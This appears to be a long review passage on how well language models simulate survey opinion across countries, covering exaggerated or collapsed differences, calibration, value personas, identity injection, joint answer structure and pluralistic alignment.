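Collapse, whether complete or partial, raises the share of "yes" answers in both countries. Representativeness raises it in Country B but lowers it in Country A, because answering "no" distinguishes A from B. In this example, it turns A's "yes" majority into a minority. The size of the gap between the countries would be poor evidence on its own, since partial collapse also widens it, so a researcher should check whether the majority answer became more or less common in each country.

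Another test would be to change the country that Britain is compared with. Representativeness predicts that a model will describe British views on alcohol differently when the prompt also asks about Pakistani views than when it also asks about Japanese views. Collapse gives no reason to expect a difference. A third test would be to restore the disagreement within each country, for instance by sampling from a base model. If the exaggeration disappeared, collapse would be the more likely cause. Grief-Albert and colleagues' results for American groups point toward collapse. Their post-trained models made the differences between groups about twice as large as they are, while their base models made the groups somewhat too similar.

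One well-documented error doesn't fit either explanation easily. When Durmus and colleagues prompted a model to answer as a Russian, it answered that sex between unmarried adults is unacceptable. That was not the most common answer in Russia, and Americans chose it about as often as Russians did. The model's answer may reflect a comparison with some more permissive country, or simply Russia's conservative reputation.

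### The same question in many languages

Asking a model questions in the local language without naming the country, as a company might do to avoid stereotypes, doesn't ensure that the answers reflect local opinion. Models give different moral answers in different languages, and *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) concludes from such differences that multilingual models adapt their moral reasoning to each language instead of imposing English norms everywhere. But answers can vary between languages without matching the views of the people who speak them.

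*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the moral judgments of 13 open models with those of people in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgments differed substantially between languages, but they generally agreed best with people's when the question was in English, even when the human judgments came from Chinese sources or from speakers of each language.

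In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) looked directly at the distances between countries. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how justifiable 13 actions are, from 1 to 10, using questions that appear in both the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. The model answered each question ten times in every survey language, with no country named. For countries surveyed in several languages, the researchers weighted the model's average in each language by the share of interviews conducted in it.

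In the model's answers, WEIRD countries were closer to the rest of the world than they are in the surveys. Distances within each group changed little or grew slightly, except between countries that share a language. The study used the model's Spanish answers for Argentina, Chile and Mexico, so their simulated views had to be identical. It also compares only averages, so it can't show whether the model reproduced disagreement within any country.

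The results depended strongly on the topic. On tax evasion, bribery, fare dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned the action almost completely in every language, and the differences between countries nearly vanished. On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers clustered around those typical of WEIRD countries. Vicario and colleagues describe the model in one place as more restrictive on these subjects than people elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with their own observation that WEIRD countries are more accepting, which would make the model too permissive for non-WEIRD countries.

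The same model, given the same form of prompt, erased differences between countries on bribery but created them on political violence. People in nearly all the surveyed countries reject political violence, but the model's answers ranged from the middle of the scale to its extremes, depending on the language. The researchers suggest that the model interpreted the term differently across languages, perhaps as referring to more serious acts in some than in others.

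## Methods that try to restore the spread

The most detailed personas in Chae and colleagues' study usually brought models closer to the survey but nearly erased the differences between countries. A method that corrects one distortion can leave another untouched or make it worse, so it matters whether it corrects the centre of opinion, the disagreement within a country or the differences between countries. Asking a model for percentages produces no individual respondents. Ziaei tried mixing models and rewarding popular answers but did not recover the real disagreement within countries. Other researchers have tried more ambitious methods, most of which use more survey data.

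### Training on whole distributions

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained models on the full distribution of each country's answers. Each entry in their dataset pairs a question and a country with the survey's shares. For Andorrans' interest in politics, for example, these are 15 per cent very interested, 29 per cent somewhat, 28 per cent not very and 28 per cent not at all. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the survey's shares (*p*ᵢ) and the model's probabilities for the answer letters (*q*ᵢ):

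Σ *p*ᵢ log(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

This is 0 only when the two distributions match.

The training data came from the World Values Survey and covered 46 countries and topics such as trust, migration and the economy. The researchers held back eight African countries, a group of eleven countries with medium GDP, and 61 questions about politics. They trained seven models with up to 32 billion parameters. These are the scores for the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B, which gained the most (1 is a perfect match):

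| | Before training | After training | After training, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

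The model did better on new countries than on new questions. The base version of Llama 3 improved much less, from an average of 0.765 to 0.812, because it started higher. After training, all seven models averaged between 0.80 and 0.83.

Most of the improvement did not depend on the country, as the last column shows. Training raised the average score across the seven models by 0.11, and about three quarters of that gain remained when the prompt named a random country. The models had mainly learned how people in general tend to answer survey questions. They also became more sensitive to the country. Naming the right country instead of a random one raised the score by 0.026 after training, compared with 0.005 before. But the order of the answers still mattered as much as the country. Shuffling the options lowered Llama's average from 0.823 to 0.782, while naming a random country lowered it to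 0.786.

After training, the models' answers still varied less from country to country than the survey answers did. Training slightly increased the differences between countries in the base version of Llama 3 but reduced them in the post-trained version. Cao and colleagues did not report the spread within countries separately, but a closer match to the survey probably means a wider spread in models that had put most of their probability on one answer letter.

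In the paper, training with cross-entropy scored only 0.809 on the training questions in African countries, against 0.881 for the Kullback–Leibler loss. This gap is puzzling because the two losses should train a model identically when the target is the full human distribution. They then differ only by the entropy of the human answers, which is constant. Either the cross-entropy version used a different target, such as the most common answer, or results vary a lot between runs.

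The other puzzle is the score of a simple baseline that predicts the average distribution of the training countries. On the training questions in African countries, it scored 0.509, worse than any of the untrained models. A similar average was off by only 0.022 in Chae and colleagues' study. Their countries and questions were different, but it is hard to see how an average could do so badly. The baseline is worth recalculating because it would show whether a trained model predicts Kenyan opinion better than the average of other countries does.

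### Training aimed at the worst errors

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a less resource-intensive method, training a model only on the groups it simulates worst. The researchers used a question about how important God is in the respondent's life, from 1 to 10, and compared models' answers with those of 63 demographic groups in the United States, Slovakia and China. The five groups simulated worst were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

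The researchers trained each model on its five groups' answers to non-religious questions, using 200 to 236 questions per group. Training took less than 15 minutes. The target was always the group's most common answer, so the training data contained no disagreement within a group. The researchers report only the Wasserstein distance, so we can't tell how the training affected the spread.

Bielik's error fell for all five American groups, by 16.8 per cent on average. The researchers conclude that it learned cultural patterns that carry over from one topic to another. But the training may instead have raised its answers about God for every group. That would reduce the error for Americans and Slovaks, whose average answers are 6.7 and 6.4, and increase it for the Chinese, whose average is 2.8. The other results fit this explanation. Bielik's error fell by 10.4 per cent for the Slovak groups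 and rose by 50.2 per cent for the Chinese ones. After the training, the five groups with the largest errors were all Chinese and over 50. The average change across all 58 groups that the training had not targeted was not statistically significant, because gains in one country offset losses in another.

Qwen's error grew by 13.9 per cent for the Chinese groups it was trained on and shrank by 13.5 per cent for the Americans. The paper describes this as a failed attempt to shift the model towards secular answers, but its plot for one group of older Chinese men shows their simulated answers becoming more religious. Testing both models on a question where Chinese people answer higher on the scale than Americans would help show whether the models learned anything about the countries or just moved their answers along the scale.

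### Personas built from measured values

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged and described simulated people by their values instead of their age or education. They started from real respondents' answers to the ten items behind Inglehart and Welzel's map of cultural values. For every possible answer, a language model wrote a sentence beginning with "You" that describes someone who would give it. Each persona consists of the ten sentences that match one respondent's answers.

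The sentences have to avoid suggesting too much about a person's other views. For example, a sentence about someone who opposes homosexuality should not imply that they are conservative about everything. Sentences written without this precaution led to larger errors.

To simulate a country, the researchers sampled respondents from its survey, gave the model one respondent's persona at a time with a new question, and averaged its answer probabilities across the personas. They tested 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4, on 35 World Values Survey questions. The ten countries and territories were the United Kingdom and nine from the edges of the cultural map: Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana and Jordan.

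Error was the difference between the simulated and real averages, as a share of the scale. For most combinations of model and country, value personas produced smaller errors than prompts with a country's name or a demographic profile. Errors fell most for countries that training text tends to cover poorly, such as Ghana. The models already did fairly well on Britain when the prompt only named the country, so the gap between Britain and the other countries narrowed.

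All ten items improved the estimates on average, but not every item helped everywhere. One item measures whether people put freedom and participation ahead of order and stable prices. Including it improved the estimates for Japan and Sweden but made them worse for Colombia and Puerto Rico.

Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but made only a modest difference to value personas. This suggests that the ten sentences already contain much of what the models would otherwise infer from a country's name. The averages improved, but the answers still varied much less than people's do.

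### Widening the answers without moving the average

A higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied, but on an ordered scale it also tends to pull the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues correct for this. If *p*ₖ is the model's probability for the answer with score *r*ₖ, the calibrated probability is

*q*ₖ ∝ *p*ₖ^(1/T) × exp(β*r*ₖ)

The temperature T sets the spread. The second factor tilts the distribution towards one end of the scale, and a computer searches for the β that restores the original average. In this invented example, T is 2 and β is about −0.33:

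| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answers | 2% | 90% | 7% | 1% | 2.07 | 0.35 |
| Temperature only | 9.7% | 65.2% | 18.2% | 6.9% | 2.22 | 0.71 |
| Temperature and tilt | 14.2% | 68.4% | 13.7% | 3.7% | 2.07 | 0.65 |

The researchers calibrated the temperature for each question using the human answers to all the other questions. The resulting answers varied about as much as people's did. Lowering the temperature increased the error in the averages for every kind of prompt. Taking only the model's most likely answer, as many studies do, can therefore also worsen the estimate of the average.

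Calibration preserves the model's estimated average, even if it is wrong. It also can't show which views are missing. A population that splits 50, 15, 13 and 22 per cent across the four answers has the same average of 2.07, but most people are at the two ends. No values of T and β would turn the example's single peak into that shape. The polarisation would have to come from personas that give different answers.

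### Survey answers that predict survey answers

Value personas use information from the same people whose opinions the model has to predict, and some test questions are close to the persona items. One persona item asks how important God is, and test questions ask how important religion is and how often the person attends services. Another item asks whether abortion is justifiable, and a test question asks the same about divorce. The personas also include an item on signing petitions, and the test includes questions on boycotts and demonstrations.

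The method improved results on most questions, and someone who already has ten answers from each Ghanaian respondent could reasonably use it to estimate an eleventh. But because it needs respondents' earlier answers, it cannot simulate a country that nobody has surveyed. Its advantage over a prompt that only names Ghana is also partly due to the additional information it receives.

The comparison with demographic personas is fairer because both describe real respondents. The researchers also gave models the ten answers as plain examples, which worked less well than the sentences, so the sentences help the model use the information. A more demanding test would compare the language model with a regression that predicts the new answer from the same ten items, fitted to data from other countries. If the regression did as well, the performance would be due to the survey answers. Leaving out every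 test question on the same topic as one of the items would also help.

### Adding identities inside the model

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Parametric Social Identity Injection and Diversification in Public Opinion Simulation*, changed a model's internal calculations while it was answering. A language model passes text through a series of layers, each of which produces new lists of numbers called hidden states. When the researchers simulated 500 people, the hidden states grew further apart in the middle layers and then bunched together in the upper ones. They suspected that a written persona loses its influence as it passes through the model.

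One method adds an identity directly to the model's hidden states. To represent "married", for example, the researchers have the model answer a set of questions as various married people and average its hidden states. They then subtract the average for all marital statuses, which leaves a vector (a list of numbers) representing what distinguishes married people in the model's hidden states. When the model simulates a married respondent, the software adds this vector to its hidden states, along with random noise so that respondents with the same traits can differ.

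Different traits go into different layers: living with one's parents into the lower ones, religion into the middle, and education and social class into the upper ones. The last layer also receives a vector trained on text in English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish or Russian, and the software translates the prompt into that language.

The test used 259 World Values Survey questions and 100 simulated people, based on respondents drawn at random from the whole survey. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B. The entropy gap is the difference in normalised entropy between the model's answers and people's. Smaller values are better in both columns.

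| | Kullback–Leibler divergence | Entropy gap |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questioning | 1.29 | 0.633 |
| Persona in the prompt | 0.81 | 0.383 |
| Full method | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| Without language vectors | 0.46 | 0.042 |
| Without noise | 0.57 | 0.207 |
| Without demographic vectors | 0.67 | 0.273 |

The overall entropy gap of 0.004 makes the match look better than it is. The gap was at least 0.016 in each of the four groups of questions, so the overall figure must be smaller because Llama's answers were too varied on some topics and too uniform on others, and these errors partly cancelled out. Llama also had the best overall result of the four models tested. For Qwen2.5-14B, the gap fell from 0.772 to 0.212.

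Much of the restored variety comes from the random noise, without which Llama's entropy gap was about 50 times as large. The researchers also picked each simulated person's language at random, so a Brazilian might answer in Russian with the Russian vector. This could make the answers more varied in a worldwide sample without improving the simulation of any country. The test spreads 100 people over more than 60 countries, so it cannot measure disagreement within one country or differences between countries.

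The method needs no training on survey answers, but Wang and colleagues used them to design it. They tried each trait in every layer of Qwen2.5-7B and kept the layer that brought the output closest to human responses. A stronger test would choose the layers using one set of questions and countries, then measure the spread on new questions in other countries.

### Four remedies across 59 countries

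Jian and colleagues asked whether remedies make models more evenly accurate across countries. They define accuracy as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over the demographic groups in each country. Their inequality index is the standard deviation of the countries' accuracies divided by their mean, so a lower index means more even accuracy.

GLM-4-9B had the highest average accuracy of the nine models, 0.739, but its accuracy was less even than that of the older ChatGLM3-6B, with an inequality index of 0.049 compared with 0.029. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the two largest models, was the least even at 0.055. Models tended to simulate people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately.

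The researchers then tested two changes to the prompt and two kinds of further training:

- **Native language.** They wrote the prompts in Chinese, Arabic or Spanish for countries where people speak those languages. This generally raised accuracy, but not in every model.
- **Added information.** The prompt included the same demographic group's real answers to three other survey questions. This improved both accuracy and evenness more often than native-language prompts did.
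- **Continued training on a language.** They tested versions of Llama 2 7B that other developers had trained further on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. Accuracy rose for the targeted language groups, but by unequal amounts.
- **Preference training.** They trained models on people's or an AI model's choices between replies. Neither accuracy nor evenness improved systematically, though human choices generally did less harm to accuracy.

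A remedy can raise a model's average accuracy while increasing inequality between countries, because the countries that the model already simulates well may gain the most. Suppose its accuracy is 0.70 in one country and 0.60 in another, which gives an inequality index of 0.077. If a remedy raises these figures to 0.80 and 0.62, the average rises from 0.65 to 0.71, but the index also rises, to 0.127. Adding a page of background may help more when the model already knows a lot about the country. Continued training in Arabic helps a country only to the extent that the new text reflects its people's views.

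The index can understate inequality when accuracy is high. Accuracies of 0.98 and 0.96 give an index of only 0.01, although the error in the second country is twice as large. The study also includes demographic groups with as few as 11 respondents. For a group that small, chance alone would give even a perfect model an average divergence of about 0.05 on a question with four answers, so countries with many small groups will look harder to simulate than they are.

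Similar accuracy across countries doesn't mean that a model reproduces the differences between them. A model that gave the same world-average answers for every country could have fairly similar accuracy for each one while erasing all national differences.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Human data needed | Centre of opinion | Spread within countries | Differences between countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
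| Training on distributions | Answer shares for many countries and questions | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Still too small |
| Training on the worst groups | Those groups' most common answers | Not reported separately | Not reported | Not reported |
| Value personas | Ten answers from each sampled person | Better, most of all in poorly covered countries | Still too small | Not measured directly |
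| Calibration | Human answers to other questions | Unchanged | Close to the survey | Averages stay as far apart as before |
| Identity injection | Profiles, and survey answers to choose the layers | Not reported separately | Measured only in a worldwide sample | Not measured |
| Added information | A group's answers to three other questions | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | Not measured |

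We can't rank these methods by their published scores, because the studies used different questions, countries and measures, and none tested another study's method on its own data.

The available data limit which methods a researcher can use. In a country with no survey at all, a researcher could use a model trained on other countries' distributions or write the prompt in the local language. Calibration could also work there with a temperature setting calibrated on other countries' data, but Abels and colleagues did not test this. Value personas and added information need at least a short survey of the population. With that survey, the researcher could also use ordinary statistics, which beat the language model in Wang's European study.

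Calibration suits a model that gets the averages right but makes the spread too narrow. It widens the spread of each country's answers without moving the averages, so simulated countries overlap more. This helps if plain prompts have exaggerated the differences between countries. If detailed personas have already made countries too similar, calibration would correct the disagreement within each country but further reduce the divergence between countries.

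## Whether a matching distribution shows more than surface conformity

Suppose that a model, after calibration or further training, gives nearly the same answer shares as a country's survey on every question tested. That match alone does not show that the model represents the country's views. The survey already supplied those shares, so people who use such a model usually want to learn something else, such as which opinions go together, who holds them, or how people would answer a question that no survey has asked. The match does not show whether the model is right about these things.

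*Surface conformity* is output that meets the target on the measure tested without reproducing what lies behind the human answers. A short program could do this by storing the share of respondents who gave each answer and drawing answers at random in those proportions. Every distribution would match the survey's, but the program would contain no information about any individual respondent. Language models can also reach similar output in different ways. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that in one field, models were about equally accurate but differed greatly in how closely their decision process matched the intended one.

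### Right totals, wrong combinations

In this invented country, half the people want the government to reduce income differences, and half want the country to admit more immigrants. The three simulations get both totals right.

| | Yes to both | Only income | Only immigration | No to both | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.2 |
| Unconnected answers | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 |
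| Over-consistent answers | 45% | 5% | 5% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Reversed link | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% | −0.2 |

Any measure that checks each question separately would give all three simulations a perfect score. But 40 per cent of the real population says yes to exactly one of the two questions, compared with only 10 per cent in the over-consistent simulation. A party hoping to win those voters would greatly underestimate their number if it relied on that simulation.

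The table shows joint structure, which is how the same people's answers to different questions are related. The wording of the questions does not predict this structure well. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) gives the example of gun control and reproductive rights, which seem unrelated even though opinions on them are linked.

In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that better matches a group's answers to single questions also better matches how those answers relate to each other. They used 193 World Values Survey questions and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans, people in the Middle East, liberals and conservatives. A small model, Phi-3, answered each question 500 times for each group. They compared prompts that named the group with OpinionGPT,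 a set of Phi-3 variants trained on Reddit posts by members of each group. On single questions, OpinionGPT improved the match more than the prompts did for eight of the ten groups.

The researchers then calculated how closely the groups' averages rose and fell together for every pair of questions with ordered answers. They correlated this pattern with the survey's and did the same for 12 broad topics. A score of 1 means the two patterns agree perfectly.

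| | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Group named in the prompt | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Survey averages shuffled among the groups | −0.004 | 0.001 |
| Half of the survey respondents against the other half | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Neither method came close to the human pattern, and OpinionGPT, which had the better totals, matched it less well. That ranking is uncertain, though, because Williams and colleagues also found that OpinionGPT had slightly smaller errors in the correlations between questions (0.638 against 0.679).

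The study also compares averages of overlapping groups, not individuals. Any row of the first table could hold within every group without changing that group's averages. The results therefore show that one small model gets the pattern of differences between groups wrong, but not how it would combine opinions within a person.

### Simulated people are too consistent

The best evidence on individuals comes from the United States. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compares 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions. It measures constraint, political scientists' term for how well a person's view on one issue predicts their views on others. One of its measures is the share of all variation in answers that lies along a single axis, such as left to right.

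Simulated respondents showed substantially more constraint than real ones, meaning that their opinions on different issues were more closely linked. The main axis of opinion explained too much of the variation in their answers, and weaker patterns that cut across it were missing. When Barrie and Cerina held the traits in the profiles constant, constraint fell far more among the simulated respondents than among the real ones. Much of the extra consistency therefore came from how the models used those traits.

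Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the effect in three American surveys. Answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated among simulated people as among real ones. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1-Sol, the only model that answered all of a person's questions in one request, so its earlier answers may have influenced the later ones.

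This over-consistency is surprising, because the usual procedure ought to make answers too *loosely* connected. If *P* is a person's profile and *X* and *Y* are their answers to two questions,

Cov(*X*, *Y*) = Cov(E[*X* | *P*], E[*Y* | *P*]) + E[Cov(*X*, *Y* | *P*)]

The first term comes from differences between profiles, and the second from links between answers among people who share a profile. When a researcher sends each question in a separate request, the model cannot see its other answers, so the second term is zero. Even a model that simulated every question perfectly would therefore lose part of the real correlation between answers. If the correlations are still too high, the profile must influence the model's answers much more than it influences real people's.

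Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found the same thing in Europe. They took 500 respondents from each of 28 countries in the European Social Survey and wrote a profile of each, listing the country, nine facts about the person's life and 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions for each profile, one request at a time.

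The researchers calculated the effective number of dimensions in the answers, which would be 15 if the questions were unrelated and 1 if the answers were perfectly correlated. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. That corresponds to a typical correlation between two questions of about 0.20 among people and 0.36 to 0.38 in the simulations. These figures pool all 28 countries, so some of the correlation reflects differences between countries, and the simulations could match the structure of people's answers better or worse within any one country.

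*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends that evaluators count it as a failure when synthetic data has a cleaner structure than human data. Analysts hope to find clear patterns, so they can easily mistake a tidy result for a good one.

Even a correct joint structure would not prove much without a baseline. A Gaussian copula is a statistical method that uses a survey's answer shares and correlations to generate invented respondents who roughly reproduce them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) treats it as the most important baseline for language models, because a model that cannot beat it adds nothing to the correlations already in the human data. Suchecki and Florès cite a test by Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) of how well simulated respondents cover the range of complete answer sets that real people give. All six language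 models did worse than a copula, and also worse than drawing each answer independently from the survey totals, which ignores joint structure.

Giving the model people's past answers appears to help. *Matching-LLM* (2024) did this for American and Chinese respondents and reports that it preserved the correlations better. For the Americans, the model alone agreed with the human pattern on 15 of the 19 pairs of questions for which a correlation could be calculated. With past answers, it agreed on 23 of 30. The success rates are almost equal (79 and 77 per cent), so the gain is that a correlation could be calculated for 11 more pairs. The model alone had probably given everyone the same answer to some questions, which leaves the correlation undefined. Past answers without any language model also agreed on 23 of 30, so for these respondents the gain came from the survey data.

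### Variation that belongs to the right people

Moving answers from one simulated person to another leaves a country's totals unchanged. A matching distribution therefore cannot show whether the right people hold each view. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other choose an answer. A model that swaps the two figures still gets the total exactly right. Calling the groups older and younger people, and adding two other errors, gives this table:

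| | Older people: yes | Younger people: yes | Whole country: yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Groups swapped | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Random answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Exaggerated groups | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The random answers matter most for methods that restore a lost spread, because adding noise is the easiest way to do it. A researcher who has real respondents' profiles and answers can check for this:

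1. Ask each question several times with the same profile. Differences between the repeats are noise, and only the remaining variation depends on the profile.
2. Compare that remaining variation with the real differences between profiles, in both direction and size.
3. Shuffle the simulated answers among the profiles. The totals stay the same, but the match with individual respondents should get worse. If it doesn't, the spread has nothing to do with the people described.

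The model in Wang's European study would fail at the first step, since nearly all the variation within its simulated countries was noise between runs. Suchecki and Florès found a different problem. The variances in this table are averages over the 15 questions, as shares of the variance in people's answers:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
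| Explained by the profile | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the profile | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the person described | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Gemini's variance corresponds to a σ_r of about 0.93, which would pass most tests of spread. But most of that variance comes from differences between profiles, whereas most human variation is among people with similar profiles. This pattern resembles the exaggerated groups in the previous table.

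Country also had less influence on the models' answers than on real people's, and personal values had more. The value in the profile closest in meaning to the question tended to have the most influence. For example, a model might infer how worried someone is about climate change mainly from how much they care about nature. That inference is reasonable, but real people's answers fit the pattern much less consistently than the models' did.

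Suchecki and Florès write that the models' answers barely track the person behind the profile. That is a little harsh, because a profile contains limited information about anyone. Even the typical answer for a profile, estimated from the survey itself, has a correlation of only 0.44 with individuals' actual answers, so no method that uses only the profile could do much better. The models reached about 60 per cent of this limit.

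Running a model repeatedly does not restore the individual variation missing from its answers. When GPT-5-mini answered for the same 1,000 profiles three times, the variation between runs was only 12 per cent of the human variation that profiles leave unexplained. More randomness would fill the gap, but it would make simulated people less consistent than real people, who mostly repeat their answers. In one of the surveys that Bang and colleagues used, respondents answered the same questions twice, ten days apart, and moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1 per cent of cases. When the researchers raised Qwen's temperature, told it to avoid stereotypes or gave it life stories, simulated people switched sides in 14.9 to 18.1 per cent of cases, so a company that surveyed them twice would see changes of opinion that had not occurred.

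Bang and colleagues therefore gave each simulated person lasting individual traits: a level of interest in politics, a set of values, and views on particular issues that differ from their party's. They then made each person's answers more consistent and adjusted the totals to match the survey's. Qwen's simulated people now switched sides in 7.4 per cent of cases. When the simulated people were 90 per cent as consistent as real people, the error in the correlations was 1.65, compared with 2.15 for the best of the six other kinds of persona and 1.10 between two samples of real people.

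But the researchers assigned the traits at random, so a simulated Republican with unusual views on taxes is no more likely than any other to match the real Republican behind the profile. Bang and colleagues acknowledge that they match populations, not individuals. On Qwen, they got nearly the same result (1.74) by using the traits to shift the answers arithmetically, without showing the traits to the model, so most of that improvement did not depend on what the model had learned about people. On Gemma, the arithmetic hardly helped, which suggests that the model did contribute to the improvement there.

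### Whether the match carries over

If training has taught a model something about a population, the model should also do better on questions it has not seen. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, a very small model, on the answer shares for 70 per cent of about 1,500 questions from Pew's American surveys. He used another 15 per cent to choose the best version and the last 15 per cent to test it.

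| | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| After training, questions used in training | 0.12 |
| After training, new questions | 0.13 |
| Best temperature for each question, chosen with the survey answers | 0.11 |

The improvement carried over almost completely to new questions. However, changing one setting, the temperature, produced more than half of it. That part of the gain came from making the answers less concentrated, which required no knowledge of American opinion. Jo also split the questions into the three sets at random, so similar questions from the same poll could have ended up in both training and testing.

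In a second, more demanding experiment, Jo used eight topics, including religion, gender, politics and COVID-19, training the model on one at a time and testing it on the other seven. Results improved for nearly every combination. The largest gains came from training on COVID-19 or politics and testing on trust in institutions, and from training on technology and testing on the culture around it, such as online dating. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely two topics are related.

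That may explain the largest gains, but we would also expect almost universal improvement if the model had simply learned to spread its answers. To separate the two, a researcher could fit a temperature on the first topic, apply it to the second, and count only the improvement beyond that. Jo did not test countries. When Cao and colleagues trained on many countries, about three quarters of the gain remained even if the prompt named the wrong country, so most of what carried over there was general too.

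Training also changed the model in ways unrelated to opinion. After training on the Pew questions, it did worse on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Jo trained another copy on *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess the most popular answers among 100 people. The total variation distance between its answers and human answers on new questions fell by only 7 points, to 0.67. This copy did better on the knowledge test, but it left about a third of its short stories unfinished and told jokes without punchlines.

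A match can also fail to carry over to a new situation. Bang and colleagues simulated an experiment in which people read a news-style message, for instance about crime, before saying how much the government should spend. The message changed real people's answers on its own topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average, but changed the answers of Qwen's simulated people by 0.64. Adjusting the simulated answers to be more consistent and to match the totals of people who had read no message raised the average error in the effects from 0.44 to 0.70. A campaign that tested its slogans on this simulated population would greatly overestimate their effect, even though the population's starting opinions matched the survey.

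### What a flawed simulation can still do

A model that makes countries too similar can still rank them correctly, which is enough for many practical questions, such as where to start a campaign. Suchecki and Florès consider simulated respondents suitable for exploring the likely direction of a result, testing questionnaires and comparing broad segments of a population. They cite a study by Maier and colleagues (2025) of 57 surveys on personal-care products, in which simulated buyers ranked the products about 90 per cent as reliably as a repeat survey of people would. The manufacturer Colgate-Palmolive helped develop the method, so independent tests would be useful.

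Being too typical is an advantage when the aim is to estimate the typical answer for a profile. Gemini's answer correlated 0.59 with that typical answer, while a single real person's answer correlated 0.44. Averaging the answers of two real people with that profile would give a correlation of about 0.57, and averaging three would give about 0.65. For ranking profiles, one simulated answer is therefore about as useful as two interviews. Three interviews would give a better estimate, while asking the model a third time would add little. Correlation also ignores any constant error, such as a model overestimating everyone's trust by the same amount.

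A model that simulates a population poorly may still have the information about it. Models usually give a more accurate distribution when asked for it directly than when they simulate individual respondents, and the same may be true of how answers to different questions relate. Bang and colleagues cite a finding by Ma and Powell (2025) that models predict the links between pairs of attitudes fairly well for a population as a whole. A researcher who needs to know how many people would say yes to both questions in the first table might get a better estimate by asking the model for that percentage than by counting simulated people.

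### Should a model mirror a country at all?

All these tests assume that matching the population is the goal. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three ways in which a model can do justice to disagreement:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
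- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully answers from a particular perspective when asked to.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives a numerical example of a matching distribution, in which 70 per cent of people hold an opinion and the model produces it 70 per cent of the time. Whether this is desirable depends on if the model is giving its own answer, forecasting a group's answers or simulating the group's members.

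The case for mirroring is weakest when a user asks the model what it thinks. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's people believe that violence against a political opponent can be justified. If a million users asked an assistant that mirrored the country for its view, it would tell about 50,000 of them, at random, that such violence can be justified. Sorensen and colleagues recognise that a distributional model repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. They also ask whose distribution a general assistant such as ChatGPT should follow, since its users live in many countries. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) adds that copying the way a population's opinions divide on moral questions may amplify the population's existing biases.

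Giving everyone the same answer is still open to a good objection. One adviser who always recommends the same side of an open question has little effect on public opinion, but a few models doing so could have a larger effect because they now advise a great many people. Sorensen and colleagues see support for human diversity as an aim in itself and point out that exposure to different ideas improves deliberation. An Overton answer would serve that aim better than a random draw, because every user would see the disagreement. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such answers.

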